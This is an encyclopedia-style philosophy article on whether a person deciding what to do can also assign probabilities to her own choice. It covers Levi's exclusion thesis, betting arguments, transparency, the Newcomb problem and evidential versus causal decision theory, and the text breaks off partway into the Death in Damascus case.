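# Whether to treat one's own choice as a cause or as evidence when deliberating

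## Deciding what to do and predicting what one will do

A person deciding what to do can see her choice as something she brings about, and also as an event that she or anyone else might predict and draw conclusions from. Decision theorists, philosophers of action and writers on free will disagree about how these two views fit together, and in particular about whether the person choosing may take both at once.

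Suppose that Ruth has been offered a job in another city and must reply by Friday. A friend who has known her for twenty years predicts that she will take it. He has good grounds, since she is bored where she is, she has accepted every offer of this kind before, and her sister lives in the new city. Ruth trusts his judgement about her, but she is still undecided, and she still has to make the decision herself by thinking about the salary, the move and what she would leave behind. Weighing reasons in order to settle what to do is called *deliberation*.

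### "Will I?" and "shall I?"

When Ruth asks "Will I take the job?", she is asking what a particular person will do. Her friend, her employer or a bookmaker can ask the same question about her, and all of them answer it from evidence. When she asks "Shall I take the job?", others can advise her, but only she can settle the question, by considering the reasons for and against taking it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares a player who predicts that she will lose a match with a player who decides to throw it. Both view the future as one in which they lose, but the first has a belief, which she holds because her opponent is stronger, while the second has an intention, which she holds because she sees some point in losing.

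The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe used the example "I am going to fail this exam", which can be a gloomy forecast or the announcement of a plan. To tell the two apart, Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, looked at how the speaker would justify the statement. She thought it no use to appeal to an intuitive sense of the difference or to look inward for a special feeling of intending. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, gives sample justifications: a student who is forecasting might say that he has failed every other exam in the course, while a student with a plan might say that he wants to annoy his parents. The reply "because I always do what I want" is harder to classify because it looks like evidence even though the speaker is expressing an intention. Speaks points out that it is evidence only if one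 already supposes that the student intends to fail.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler quote Anscombe as saying that the reasons behind an intention suggest "what it would be good to make happen with a view to an objective". The same fact can be evidence for a prediction or a reason for an intention. For example, the fact that Ruth's sister lives in the new city gives her friend evidence that Ruth will go and gives Ruth a reason to go. In a companion paper, *Intending is Believing*, they make this point using Anscombe's example of a student who might predict failure because an exam is hard, or might choose to fail because it is hard, perhaps to prove a point. The prediction and the choice differ in how the student gets from the fact to the conclusion.

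Anscombe's contemporary Stuart Hampshire made the same distinction and built a theory of freedom on it, partly in a paper with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). Hieronymi takes from him the image of two routes to a view of one's own future. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Hampshire, Stuart Newton (1914–2004)*, he also held that people can always stand back from a prediction of their own acts, and that doing so changes the situation. Once Ruth has heard her friend's remark, for example, she can ask whether to do as he expects, and the remark becomes one of the things she considers.

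Predicting that one will do something, however confidently, is not the same as deciding to do it. Hieronymi gives the example of neuroscientists who implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk, but the prediction does not make her walk. For her to walk intentionally, the scientists must also get her to decide to walk. She will decide by thinking of something in favour of walking, such as the fresh air, and evidence about the chip does not help her do that.

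This does not mean that a deliberator should keep predictions about herself out of her reasoning. A player may throw a match because she expects to lose anyway and would rather save her strength. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), Stephen White considers the proposal that an agent should treat a choice as hers to make and not predict it at all. He thinks this goes too far, because people who know they procrastinate or lose their tempers have some responsibility to manage those tendencies. How much an agent may rely on self-prediction is therefore open to argument, and three disputes arise from this question.

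### Three disputes about Ruth's choice

Ruth's friend might put the chance that she takes the job at nine in ten. Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth can rationally do the same on Wednesday, while she is still deciding. The American philosopher Isaac Levi held that she cannot. He put the claim, referred to here as the *exclusion thesis*, as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Other philosophers think she can agree with her friend and still go on to decide.

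Another dispute is about what Ruth's choice would indicate. Suppose that most people who take such jobs are restless, and that most restless people eventually leave their marriages, but that the job itself does a marriage no harm. If Ruth finds herself accepting, she has learned something discouraging about her marriage. It is unclear whether that should count against accepting, since turning the job down would not make her any less restless.

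The friend's remark raises a separate problem because it is an *announced prediction*, one that the agent hears before she acts. Ruth could take it as evidence about what she will do, as a hint that he thinks well of the job, or as an attempt to push her. She could also turn the offer down to prove him wrong. Hieronymi describes a similar case, in which a close friend or therapist tells someone facing a momentous decision that she will adopt a child. She admits, "Yes, I know I will", although she does not yet see the reasons in the way that would let her decide. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person must set her confidence aside before she can decide.

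### Credences, options and expected utility

In decision theory, a *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The friend's credence that Ruth will take the job is 0.9. A *conditional probability*, written P(B | A), is a person's credence in B, supposing that A is true. The usual definition is P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), which makes sense only if P(A) is above zero.

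An *option* is an act that the deliberator believes she can choose, and an *option-credence* is her credence that she will take a particular option among those she is now choosing between. Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks about it, whereas the way a hiker turns at a fork in the trail depends on what she believes and wants, and on how she combines the two. Options involve the kind of control the hiker has. Schwarz adds that this control does not require a will exempt from causes, since artificial intelligence researchers use decision theory for systems whose actions one can predict from their design and inputs.

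How one describes an option also matters. If a walker is unsure whether the berries on a bush are blueberries or poisonous, she should describe her option as "eat a berry from this bush" rather than "eat a blueberry", which leaves out the risk of poison. Likewise, Ruth's option is "take the job" rather than "take a job that I will come to love".

*Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an example from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student reasons that whether she passes or fails her exam, she will have had more fun if she did not study, so she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore that her probability of passing depends on whether she studies. Suppose she values passing without fun at 1, failing without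 fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2, and her probability of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Decision theorists agree about the student. They disagree about which connections between acts and outcomes should count in general, and the disagreement comes down to one term in a formula. *Evidential decision theory*, whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is the rule to choose the act with the highest value of

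V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) × u(A, K).

*Causal decision theory*, in a version that David Lewis published in 1981, is the rule to choose the act with the highest value of

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × u(A, K).

Here A is an act, and each K is a hypothesis about what would result from each option. The agent has no influence over which hypothesis is true. u(A, K) is the utility of doing A if K holds, and Σ_K means adding up the terms for all the hypotheses. For the student, one K is that she would pass whether or not she studied, another is that she would pass only by studying, and a third is that she would fail regardless. Credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in these hypotheses reproduce the chances above. If her decision to study gives her no information about which hypothesis is true, P(K | A) equals P(K), and both rules give the values 0.1 and −0.6. The rules can differ only when an act is evidence for a K that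 it does not affect.

### The Newcomb problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. The day before, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right 90% of the time, whichever act she chooses, and she knows all this. She cares only about the money, so dollars can stand in for utilities.

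| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two columns are the two hypotheses K. On the supposition that she takes one box, her credence that the million is there is 0.9; on the supposition that she takes both, it is 0.1. The evidential values are therefore

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

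V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

The evidential rule favors taking one box by a wide margin, and it would still favor one box if the predictor were much less accurate. If he is right with probability r, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000 × r and that of taking both is $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000, so one box is better whenever r exceeds 0.5005, which is barely above chance.

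For the causal calculation, let p be her credence that the million is in the opaque box, whatever that credence is. Then

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of p, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty and nothing she does now can change that. Defenders of one-boxing reply that people who take one box usually get $1 million. Schwarz's textbook describes a debate that has lasted more than fifty years, with no sign of consensus.

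### How each rule treats the choice

The evidential rule treats the agent's act as an event she can learn from, and the best act is the one that would be the best news if she performed it. Taking one box is good news about the contents of a box she is certain to get. If she uses the standard definition of conditional probability, she needs an option-credence above zero for each act, because otherwise P(K | A) is undefined. The size of that option-credence doesn't affect V as long as the conditional probabilities stay the same.

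Under the causal rule, K is already fixed when the agent acts, and what her choice would reveal about K does not count in comparing the acts. Her predictions about her own choice can still affect the acts' values through P(K). In the Newcomb problem, her credence that the million is there should be 0.9 times her credence that she will take one box, plus 0.1 times her credence that she will take both. If she is sure that she will take one box, taking one box has a causal value of $900,000 and taking both has a causal value of $901,000. If she is sure that she will take both, the values are $100,000 and $101,000. Taking both is ahead by $1,000 either way, so her self-prediction does no harm here.

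In other cases, whether a deliberator may hold option-credences can affect which act the causal rule favours. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, an agent may take one of three boxes. A transparent box holds £100, and the contents of a red box and a green box depend on which box a predictor foresaw her taking. If he foresaw red, the red box holds £120 and the green £130. If he foresaw green, the red box holds £90 and the green £70. If he foresaw the transparent box, both hold £100. An agent who thinks the three predictions equally likely should favour red, which averages about £103 against £100 for each of the others. But as she leans towards red, she should grow more confident that the predictor foresaw red, and then green is better.

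Philosophers have taken four main views of how a deliberator stands to her own choice. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that she has no use for credences about which option she will choose, so Ruth must leave predicting her choice to her friend while she decides what to do. Hieronymi and others hold that Ruth can be certain she will take the job and still have to decide whether to take it. Marušić and Schwenkler, and later Ratoff (2024), hold that an intention is a belief about what one will do, so when Ruth decides to take the job she forms a belief that helps make itself true. On the fourth view, earlier causes may already have fixed what Ruth will do, but the choice is still up to her because those causes work through her deliberation.

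## The view that a deliberator cannot assign probabilities to her own options

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom. When she considers what to do, she has to suppose that her own reasoning will settle the matter and that outside forces have not already done so. The exclusion thesis comes from a similar thought. If Ruth has to treat her reply as open while she decides, it seems odd for her also to hold that she is 90% likely to accept.

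Kant's own view was weaker than the exclusion thesis. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), quotes a passage in which Kant imagines knowing a man's character and circumstances so well that one could forecast his conduct as surely as an eclipse. Kant thought one could still call the man free, because one can regard anyone's acts, at any time, either as events in nature or from the standpoint of freedom. Defenders of the exclusion thesis apply the contrast more narrowly, to the acts a person is choosing between now. On their view, a friend can predict what she will choose, and she could have predicted it herself last month, but she has to stop predicting it while she decides.

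In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, White gives an example that shows why this view can seem right. A man expects to gamble away a windfall, though he agrees that it would be better to spend it on repairs. He says that he is predicting the gambling, not defending it, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White sees a kind of bad faith in this, because the man is speculating about something that is his to decide.

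### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz separates two claims. The *weak thesis* is that a person who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The *strong thesis* is that she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis has had many supporters, including Richard Jeffrey. It is appealing because if Ruth is already certain that she will decline, she has little left to decide. Spohn and Levi are the main defenders of the strong thesis.

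In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi objected to this wording of the weak thesis. Ruth can be certain that she will either accept or decline, so she can make at least one trivial prediction with probability 1 while deliberating. Levi also distinguished having probability 0 from being impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will converge on a half with probability 1, but it is still possible that it will not. He therefore restated the weak thesis in terms of *serious possibility*, meaning consistency with everything the agent fully believes. Each option must be a serious possibility for her, whatever probability one might assign it.

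Levi did not think that option-credences are self-contradictory either. He wrote that an agent could have them while deliberating, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon". His strong thesis is therefore about which probabilities a rational deliberator should use. It applies only to unconditional probabilities, so Ruth may still ask how likely she is to be happy *if* she takes the job.

Even so, the strong thesis reaches well beyond Ruth's options. Suppose she thinks that her sister will spend Christmas with her with probability 0.8 if she takes the job and 0.3 if she does not. If E is the visit and A is taking the job, the probability calculus gives

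P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

A credence of 0.6 in the visit would therefore commit her to a credence of (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6 in taking the job. If she may not have a credence about the job, she may not have one about the visit or about anything else whose probability depends on her choice. Spohn and Levi both accepted this consequence.

This view, the exclusion thesis, matters a good deal to decision theory. In the Newcomb problem, the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box fixes her credence that she will take one box. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek takes such cases as evidence that causal decision theory needs the agent to have credences about her own options, because without them she has no credences in the hypotheses K. Levi instead denied that the Newcomb problem, as philosophers usually describe it, is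 a proper decision problem. He thought the exclusion thesis counted against both causal decision theory and Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory. Rabinowicz thinks the thesis is less of a threat to Jeffrey's theory, because the evidential formula contains only probabilities conditional on acts. An agent could have those without having probabilities for the acts themselves, as long as we stop defining conditional probabilities as ratios of unconditional ones.

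The weak thesis also creates a problem for game theorists, who often assume that all the players know that all of them are rational. A player who knows that she is rational, and can work out which moves are rational, knows that she will not make any others, which conflicts with the weak thesis. Rabinowicz suggests assuming only that each player believes the *other* players to be rational. He has no similar repair for models in which the players begin with shared probabilities for every combination of moves, including their own. Yang Liu (2013) concludes in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities* that a theorist looking at the game from outside can hold such probabilities but the players cannot.

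### The betting argument

One can measure someone's confidence that it will rain tomorrow by asking what she would pay for a ticket that wins a cash prize if it rains. If her credence in rain is 0.6, she should pay up to 60 cents per dollar of the prize, whatever its size. This price per dollar is her *betting rate*, and many decision theorists have identified a person's credences with her betting rates. Spohn pointed out in 1977 that this method fails when the ticket is on something the agent is about to choose.

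Suppose act A is worth $10 to a deliberator and act B is worth $8, and someone offers her a ticket that pays S dollars if she does B. Without the ticket, she would do A and have $10. If she buys the ticket for C dollars and does B, she ends up with 8 + S − C dollars, which is more than $10 only if C is less than S − 2. So she will pay up to S − 2 dollars for the ticket, and nothing if S is below 2.

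| Prize | Most she will pay for a ticket on rain | Price per dollar | Most she will pay for a ticket on B | Price per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.60 | 0.6 | $0 | 0 |
| $5 | $3 | 0.6 | $3 | 0.6 |
| $20 | $12 | 0.6 | $18 | 0.9 |

Whether she buys a ticket on B depends on how much she stands to gain, not on the odds. She would pay $10 for a $15 ticket, which puts her $5 ahead if she wins, but not $2 for a $3 ticket, which puts her only $1 ahead, although both tickets cost two-thirds of the prize. If she had a credence in doing B, she should have a steady betting rate on it, and she doesn't. She would also pay as much as $20 for a $20 ticket on A, because she can do A and get her money back. Betting rates of 0.9 on B and 1 on A cannot both be probabilities, since she can do only one of the two.

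Rabinowicz noticed that this reasoning assumes she will do B once she has the ticket. If she thought she might do A after all, she would risk losing the price of the ticket. But an agent who is certain that she will do whatever pays best is certain of her choice, which the weak thesis does not allow. He therefore tried a more cautious version, in which she merely thinks it likely that she would buy the ticket and then do B. In that case the offer itself makes her think B more probable, so the price she would pay for a ticket cannot be used to measure the credence she had before the offer.

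Hájek accepts that a deliberator has no betting rates for her options, but he concludes from this that betting rates are not always a good way to measure credences. James Joyce likewise objected that Levi relied on a flawed account of how to measure belief. Hájek gives an example that has nothing to do with choosing. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would picture himself still awake at five in the morning and would be much less confident. It would be absurd to infer that he had no opinion about falling asleep before he heard of the bet.

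The cautious version may also rule out too much. If someone offers Ruth a betting ticket on a choice she will make next year, the offer gives her a new reason to make that choice, so by the same reasoning she could have no credence about it now. Yet Levi held that people can predict their own future choices just as they predict other people's. A defender of the exclusion thesis might reply that one can test Ruth's credence about next year by supposing that she will forget the ticket as soon as she buys it, whereas someone choosing now has no time to forget. This reply preserves the difference between present and future choices, but it leaves the link between credences and betting rates as open to doubt as before.

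Rabinowicz describes a bet that would not disturb the agent's motives. The agent promises to buy or sell a ticket on B at a fixed price, as the other party demands, with no idea which he will choose. If the ticket pays $10 and her credence in doing B is 0.3, she expects to break even at $3 whether she buys or sells. She would expect to lose $1 by buying at $4 or by selling at $2. If she judges such promises by their worst expected result, she will accept only the price of $3, which matches her credence. People rarely know so little about what the other party wants, and Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty would have her refuse the deal. Still, the example shows that a credence in one's own act could have some connection with betting even though ordinary bets cannot measure it.

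### Whether option-credences have any use in choice

Spohn had a simpler argument that does not depend on bets. To choose between the two cities, Ruth needs to know what is likely to happen in each and how much she would like it. She does not need the probability that she will accept, because she takes the act she likes best, "be its probability as it may". Nobody could work out her option-credences from her preferences or actions either, so Spohn concluded that a model of her decision should leave them out. He told Rabinowicz that he thought this was why people found the strong thesis so plausible.

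Liu illustrates the idea with an example from the statistician L. J. Savage, whose theory of choice has no probabilities for acts. Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. He may be uncertain whether he will take a seaside holiday in Monterey, where he would enjoy a convertible, and that uncertainty is relevant to which car he should buy. If he likes the cars equally and tosses a coin to decide, he can say that he has an even chance of buying the convertible, but Liu thinks this probability is really about the coin.

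Rabinowicz answers that something can be useless in deliberation without being harmful. Suppose that on Monday Ruth thought, on good evidence about her habits, that she was 90% likely to accept. When she begins to deliberate on Wednesday, she still has that evidence and has learned nothing that undermines it, so it is hard to see why she should give up the opinion. Hájek takes a similar point from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In Savage's theory, how much an agent values events outside her control makes no difference to her choice, but people obviously do prefer some of those events to others.

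Critics have also argued that option-credences are useful within deliberation, for example for tracking an inclination as it grows or fades. Spohn replied that decision theory was never meant as a theory of the process of deliberating. This reasonably defends a model that leaves out option-credences. But Spohn also thought it absurd to suppose that anyone has probabilities for things under her own control, and the fact that a belief is useless for one purpose is weak evidence that nobody has it.

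### Levi's argument from rationality

Levi also opposed assigning probabilities to one's own options because he thought that an agent who did so would have to be certain that she would choose rationally, and would then have no inferior options left to reject.

He reached the first step by treating a bet and an act as a single choice. Go back to the agent for whom A is worth $10 and B is worth $8, and offer her a ticket that costs C dollars and wins S dollars if she does A. She now has four options:

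| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 10 + S − C | 8 − C |
| Refuse the ticket | 10 | 8 |

As long as the ticket costs no more than the prize, she can do no better than buy it and do A. She will therefore pay up to the full value of the prize, so her betting rate for A is 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will do A. On Levi's version of the weak thesis, an act she is certain not to do is not one of her options, so B is not an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior act from every decision, and a principle such as "choose the act with the highest expected utility" would never rule anything out. Levi thought that people use such principles to police themselves, so the principles must sometimes rule out an act they could have chosen. He concluded that a deliberator should not have option-credences.

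Rabinowicz objects to the way Levi derives the betting rate. An agent may be willing to buy the ticket and do A as a package without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow car, who is happy to change lanes and accelerate but would not accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. Levi replies that the agent has no such doubts, because she controls the whole package. If she considers the ticket on its own, as a bet on what she will eventually do, she is no longer deliberating and may predict as she likes.

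That is a fair answer about the choice Levi described, but it makes the argument depend even more on treating betting rates as credences. Levi said he had always meant his argument to be conditional on that assumption. Someone who rejects the assumption, as Rabinowicz and Joyce do, can accept that the agent would pay the full value of the prize for a ticket on A and still deny that she was certain of doing A before the offer.

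Hájek also rejects the argument that an agent can be certain of what she will choose because she knows that she is rational. A rational person can doubt her own rationality, he answers, and usually should, given how mixed the evidence is. Even if she is certain that she will pick one of the best options, she may not yet have worked out which options those are, so she may still think she might choose one that is in fact inferior. Hájek jokes that the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation", because an ideal reasoner would see the best option at once and would not need to deliberate.

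Levi's use of "option" is also somewhat strained, because he calls an act available only if the agent's full beliefs leave open that she will perform it. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which Hájek can be certain that he will order red wine and still be able to order white. Ruth, likewise, can be certain that she will accept and still be able to decline, so "choose the better job" can still guide her.

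### The defence from transparency

Yang Liu and Huw Price think that there is something right in the exclusion thesis and that one can defend it without appealing to bets. Their paper *Heart of DARCness* (2019) begins with belief. A man who asks himself whether he believes that a bridge is safe normally thinks about the bridge and not about himself. The British philosopher Roy Edgley used the term *transparency* for this way of answering a question about one's own belief by considering its subject matter. One can easily say of someone else, "She believes the bridge is safe, but it isn't". Saying "I believe the bridge is safe, but it isn't" sounds like a contradiction, even though both halves could be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.

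The American philosopher Richard Moran explained transparency by distinguishing two ways of asking "What do I believe?" Someone can ask it to describe her state of mind correctly, as a psychologist might, or to make up her mind. Moran thought nobody could always ask it the first way, because a person who never formed beliefs would have none to describe. He applied the same idea to action. If Ruth's employer asks what she is going to do, she normally thinks about the salary and the move, and answers by deciding. She then knows what she will do and can tell others, but she did not learn it by studying her past behaviour.

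Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest in a cheap bed and breakfast. Every morning the owner asks him whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. A yes to the first question is an order she can charge him for, while a yes to the second is only a forecast, which she cannot hold him to. After a week of forecasts and no orders, she asks him sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today. The added question gives him nothing new to answer, because as long as the order is his to place, he settles what he expects to order by deciding whether to order it.

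The owner's double question might also confuse him for practical reasons. He may be too sleepy to think about two things at once, in which case a digital assistant on his phone could forecast his order while he decided. His expectation may also be changing so quickly that there would be little point in him or the assistant reporting it. On Liu and Price's account, even a good forecast from the phone would not count as his own answer, because the phone is not responsible for the decision.

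Liu and Price rule out a credence that the agent bases on evidence about herself and relies on while deliberating, but not a degree of confidence that comes from a tentative decision. This distinction lets them answer an objection from Hájek. Price had argued earlier that an agent has a special authority about her own actions which overrides any mere prediction. Hájek thought this favoured assigning probabilities, because an agent who can detect a faint inclination towards the red wine that nobody else can see has better grounds than an onlooker for doing so. Liu and Price agree that she has a way of knowing that onlookers lack, but they think that in using it she gives up the one onlookers use.

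Transparency explains well why Ruth cannot answer "Shall I take the job?" by looking up her record. It is harder to show that her answer to "Will I take the job?" disappears while she deliberates. Howard Sobel, quoted by Rabinowicz, observed that a person interrupted while deliberating and asked what she will probably do can switch to that question and find that she already has an opinion. He thought that only someone trying to save a theory would claim the opinion had formed at that moment. Liu and Price allow that she may have kept some record of her earlier opinion. They deny only that it still functions as a credence while she is deciding.

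### Credences that vanish and reappear

Hájek thinks the strong thesis also implies implausible changes in belief. Suppose in the afternoon he gives himself an even chance of having red wine with dinner. According to the thesis, his credence vanishes at seven o'clock, when he starts to think about which wine to order, and reappears once he has decided, presumably close to 0 or 1. But on the usual Bayesian view, people should change their credences only in response to evidence, and he learned nothing at seven o'clock except that it was time to choose.

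The strong thesis also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, which requires a person's present credence in something to equal the average of the credences she thinks she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In the afternoon, Hájek has an ordinary credence of one half about the wine, but if he expects to have none at seven o'clock, there are no later credences to average.

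Hájek also imagines someone who knows all about an unnamed agent's options, tastes and habits, and has used them to estimate what the agent will choose. She then discovers that she is the agent. It would be strange if this made her estimate disappear. It would be stranger still if she knew only that she was one of two agents, since she would have to avoid estimating what either would do in case that agent was herself.

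Liu and Price reply that gaps of this kind are familiar, because updating takes time. Before lunch Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. A constable who reported then that she was 75% confident would mislead his superiors, since she no longer stands by that figure and has not yet reached another. Similarly, when a tennis player challenges a line call, the ruling is suspended until the electronic system gives its verdict, and a spectator's guess about that verdict does not count as a ruling.

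Liu and Price treat Hájek's other cases the same way. If Marple knows before lunch that she will spend the afternoon reconsidering, a strict reading of the Reflection Principle would leave her without a credence in the morning too, which they think counts against that reading. If it suddenly strikes her that the butler is a man she once saw in a hat shop, her opinion about that man also becomes unsettled.

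The comparison removes much of the apparent absurdity, but it fits least well at the main point of Hájek's complaint. Marple has found new evidence, whereas Hájek's diner has only begun to think about what to drink. Liu and Price acknowledge the difference and explain it by transparency. They also accept that a gap caused by slow updating need not occur in every agent. They imagine a creature that decides whether to go left or right by tossing an internal coin, and that can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. A second creature has to unplug its own processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until the processor is back in place. If people are like the second creature, they have gaps while they choose, but only because of how they happen to work.

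The comparison with Marple does not obviously answer another of Hájek's examples. While choosing his wine, he judges that he is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than his ordering a shot of petrol. A defender of the strong thesis could reply that logic alone ensures that red wine is at least as likely as red wine with port. But logic does not make petrol less likely than either, and even if the restaurant serves petrol, the diner hardly needs to suspend his opinion about whether he will drink it.

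### Vavova's reply and the verbal part of the dispute

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova argues that Hájek has defeated only a weak version of the view. His examples tend to be easy choices, such as which wine to order, and he parodies the argument from agency as a vague appeal to free will with a passing mention of Kant. But he also raises a serious objection to that argument. An onlooker can predict what someone will do without denying that she is an agent, so it is unclear why the agent could not predict her own choice in the same way.

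Vavova replies with an example from Berislav Marušić. A woman who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions is considering running a marathon. A second woman is a reliable athlete whose only obstacle is an entry lottery that she has a 30% chance of winning. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first woman can decide to keep training, whereas the athlete cannot decide to win the lottery, and the first woman would be wrong to treat her 30% like a lottery. Vavova thinks that the bookmaker also ignores the first woman's agency, but that this does no harm because the bookmaker only wants to know what will happen, while she has to decide what to do.

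Vavova thinks the runner should take her record into account. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid starting in a stressful month. Vavova claims only that deliberation *complicates* prediction, because the same evidence has a different significance for the person who is deciding. She sketches two ways to make this precise, neither of which would require a gap in the runner's credences. The runner might be more confident than the 30% suggests, or she might accept the figure but regard it as less secure than the odds in a lottery.

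Vavova therefore does not save the strong thesis, as she says herself. Her example of running a marathon also falls partly outside the thesis, because it depends on months of later choices, which Levi allowed people to predict. But she does show that someone who rejects the strong thesis still has to explain how much a person should rely on her own record. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) also retreats to a weaker claim. It suggests that a free agent's choices are not *always* predictable, even by someone with full information about her and her situation, and even if she does not choose at random. If so, she could still often predict them correctly.

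Some of the disagreement between Levi and his critics is about words. A deliberator can obviously have a credence about her choice if a credence is any stored estimate, but Levi has a much better case if a credence has to guide her bets and the values she gives her options. "Deliberation" can mean the whole process from first thoughts to final decision, or only the part in which the agent makes up her mind. Joyce uses it for the whole process and counts half-formed intentions as beliefs about what one will do, so he says that deliberators have such beliefs. But he also thinks it absurd for an agent's view of whether she *should* do something to depend on how likely she is to do it. In a companion paper, Liu and Price conclude that Joyce's quarrel with Levi is essentially terminological. "Agent" is ambiguous too, since someone might count a woman and the phone that predicts her choices as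 a single extended agent.

Agreeing on these words would not settle what the agent should do in the earlier three-box problem, where the money in the red and green boxes depends on a predictor's forecast. She needs a credence about his prediction to calculate each box's causal value, and if she thinks he is reliable, that credence commits her to one about her own choice. Under the strong thesis she can use neither credence, but if option-credences are legitimate, she can use them to compare the boxes.

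## The view that one can predict a choice while making it

Philosophers who reject the exclusion thesis think that Ruth can agree with her friend that she is 90% likely to take the job and still be deciding whether to take it. Hájek considers this the natural starting point. Ruth does not yet know what she will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty, so she may apply it to her own reply as to anything else she is unsure about. Spohn objected that such a credence has no use, and defenders of self-prediction have responded by looking for theories and decisions that need one.

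### Uses for option-credences

Hájek imagines someone choosing between posts at two universities. While she is deliberating, a dean at one of them raises the salary by $10,000. She has still not decided, but she would naturally think she is now more likely to go there than she was that morning. The estimate can also help her with other choices. If her lease runs out before she has decided about the job, she can hardly make a sensible choice about renewing it without some idea of how likely she is to move. A defender of the exclusion thesis could say that she stops deliberating about the job while she thinks about the lease, but then the thesis does not apply to much of the time that most people would describe as deciding.

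Some principles of rational belief require people to defer to better information. According to David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, someone who knows the objective chance of an event should adopt that chance as her credence. If Ruth learned while deliberating that there was a 70% chance of her accepting, this principle would require a credence of 0.7, but the exclusion thesis would forbid it. Hájek points out that the same conflict arises with any expert whose probabilities she trusts. Liu and Price dealt with the Reflection Principle by reading it less strictly, and they could do the same here, though having to make this exception more than once would count against their view.

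Game theorists also use option-credences. Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same time can follow a traffic light, and neither gains by ignoring it as long as the other obeys. This is a *correlated equilibrium*. Hájek notes that in the standard account, every player knows how likely each player, including herself, is to make each move. In a *trembling-hand equilibrium*, each player's strategy must still be good if there is a small chance that someone's hand will slip, and the players know how likely their own slips are.

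Neither example is decisive, because the exclusion thesis need not rule out either credence. Before she sees the light, a driver can give herself an even chance of stopping, but she has seen it by the time she has to act. A slip of the hand is not something a person chooses.

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms gave option-credences a much larger role. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), he modelled deliberation as an agent repeatedly revising her credences about what she will do. Hájek values this model because it connects decision theory with game theory. Decision theorists usually tell people to maximise expected utility, whereas game theorists look for *equilibria*, combinations of moves in which no player would gain by changing only her own move. In Skyrms's model, if players keep raising their credences in whichever moves have the higher expected utility, they stop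 at the game theorists' equilibria. Frank Arntzenius later based a decision theory on this model, in which deliberation ends when the agent's option-credences stop changing.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a case in 1978 in which a single agent has to think in this way. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) discusses a version in which a woman called Tereza bumps into Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he expects her to be, and he will wait there. She will die if they are in the same city and survive otherwise.

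Suppose Death's predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever city she chooses, and let p be Tereza's credence that she will go to Aleppo. Then her credence that Death will be in Aleppo should be

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

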